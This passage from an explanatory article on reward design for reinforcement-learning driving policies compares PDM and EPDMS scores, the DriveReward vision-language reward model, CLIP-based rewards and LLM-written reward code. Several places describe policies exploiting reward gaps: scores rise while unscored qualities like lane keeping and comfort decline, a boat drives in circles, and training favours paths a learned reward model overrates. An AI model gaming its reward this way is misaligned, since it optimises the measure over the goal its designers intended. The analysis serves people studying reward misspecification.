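ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive scored higher but got worse at things the score leaves out. The declines in direction and lane keeping are small compared with the failure of the boat that drove in circles, and the DiffusionDrive figures compare two released versions that may differ in other ways. NoRD improved on all four measures. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for general improvement, and it can choose only from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving.

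The formula includes comfort, but comfort has little influence on training. Only 0.14% of the plans that Zhu and colleagues evaluated failed the comfort test, and a plan that passes gains nothing by being smoother. The controller that follows each plan in the simulator also smooths out some of the jerkiness before scoring. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A different controller might follow the jerky plans more closely. When Zhu and colleagues tested models that replanned as they drove, they found that changing how the car carried out its plans could turn a gain from training into a loss.

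The EPDMS covers some of these gaps. It multiplies the score by factors for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with this broader score, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank by more than half for two models, from 4.2 points to 1.9 for ReCogDrive and from 2.9 to 0.3 for DiffusionDrive. NoRD kept most of its gain, with 9.7 points instead of 10.8.

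### DriveReward

Calculating the PDM score requires the positions of the road edges and other vehicles. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with one billion parameters to estimate the score from a front camera image and a proposed path. The model also gives two scores that the PDM formula lacks. *Command following* measures whether the car follows the navigation system's directions. *Legality* is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise.

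On 5,000 test samples, the model gave the right collision score 80.6% of the time and the right legality score 97.6% of the time. Violations were rare in the data, so a model that called every path legal would also have done well on legality. The correct answers came from Qwen3.5, a larger vision-language model, so the legality figure measures agreement between two models rather than agreement with a legal expert.

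Chen and colleagues then used the scores as rewards. On NAVSIM, training with the estimated PDM score improved three driving models by 1.2 to 1.6 points over imitation alone. They also tried the calculated PDM score together with the two new ones:

reward = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) / 16

CF is command following and LG is legality. Compared with rewarding the calculated PDM score alone, this reward raised the final PDM score by 0 to 0.6 points and slightly improved collision avoidance, but progress fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a small loss of efficiency. The two new terms may explain part of it, because they reduce the weight on progress from 5/12 (42%) to 5/16 (31%).

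The formula also penalizes breaking the law only lightly. A car that runs a red light loses at most 2/16 of the maximum reward, which it can recover by making 40 percentage points more progress. Under the EPDMS, by contrast, failing the traffic-light test reduces the score to zero.

Chen and colleagues also tested the rewards on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA.

| Training | Driving Score | Efficiency | Comfort |
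|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Estimated PDM score | 51.4 | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Calculated PDM score | 55.0 | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDM score, command following and legality | 57.1 | 128.3 | 11.4 |

Here comfort fell instead of efficiency. Most of the drop also occurred with the PDM score alone, so the two new terms were not the main cause. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the comfort part of the score rarely affects training.

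DriveReward writes an explanation that a passenger or an accident investigator could read, then gives its scores. The explanation also improves accuracy, since the model got only 71.3% of collision scores right when Chen and colleagues trained it without one. But a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong score, and nobody can work out from the network's parameters which paths it will score wrongly. An engineer has to test it on examples, which should include paths from the policy being trained, because reinforcement learning favours any path that the model scores too highly.

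### Rewards from language models

A vision-language model can also turn a written description into a reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare an overhead view of the traffic with descriptions of desirable and undesirable situations. It uses these descriptions because a single instruction such as "drive safely" is too vague to give a useful signal. When a small detector finds a possible danger, a larger model examines several video frames and describes the risk. The final reward combines these results with information about the car's motion.

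The larger models take between half a second and two seconds to answer, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds, so Huang and colleagues use them only during training. In CARLA, their car's collisions had an average severity of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier method that used a vision-language model. Collision rates stayed low even without the explicit penalty for crashing, which suggests that the descriptions gave the car useful warnings before a crash. Anyone can read the descriptions, but the number that CLIP assigns to a scene is as hard to check as DriveReward's scores.

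A language model can instead write the reward function as code. Han and colleagues applied this approach to driving in AutoReward (2024). Abouelazm and colleagues object that its rewards still add several terms into a single number, so a language model now sets the trade-offs in place of an engineer.

Any programmer can at least inspect the code, which is not true of a learned reward model. As with any hand-written reward, an engineer can also use it to compare the returns of good and bad drives before any training.
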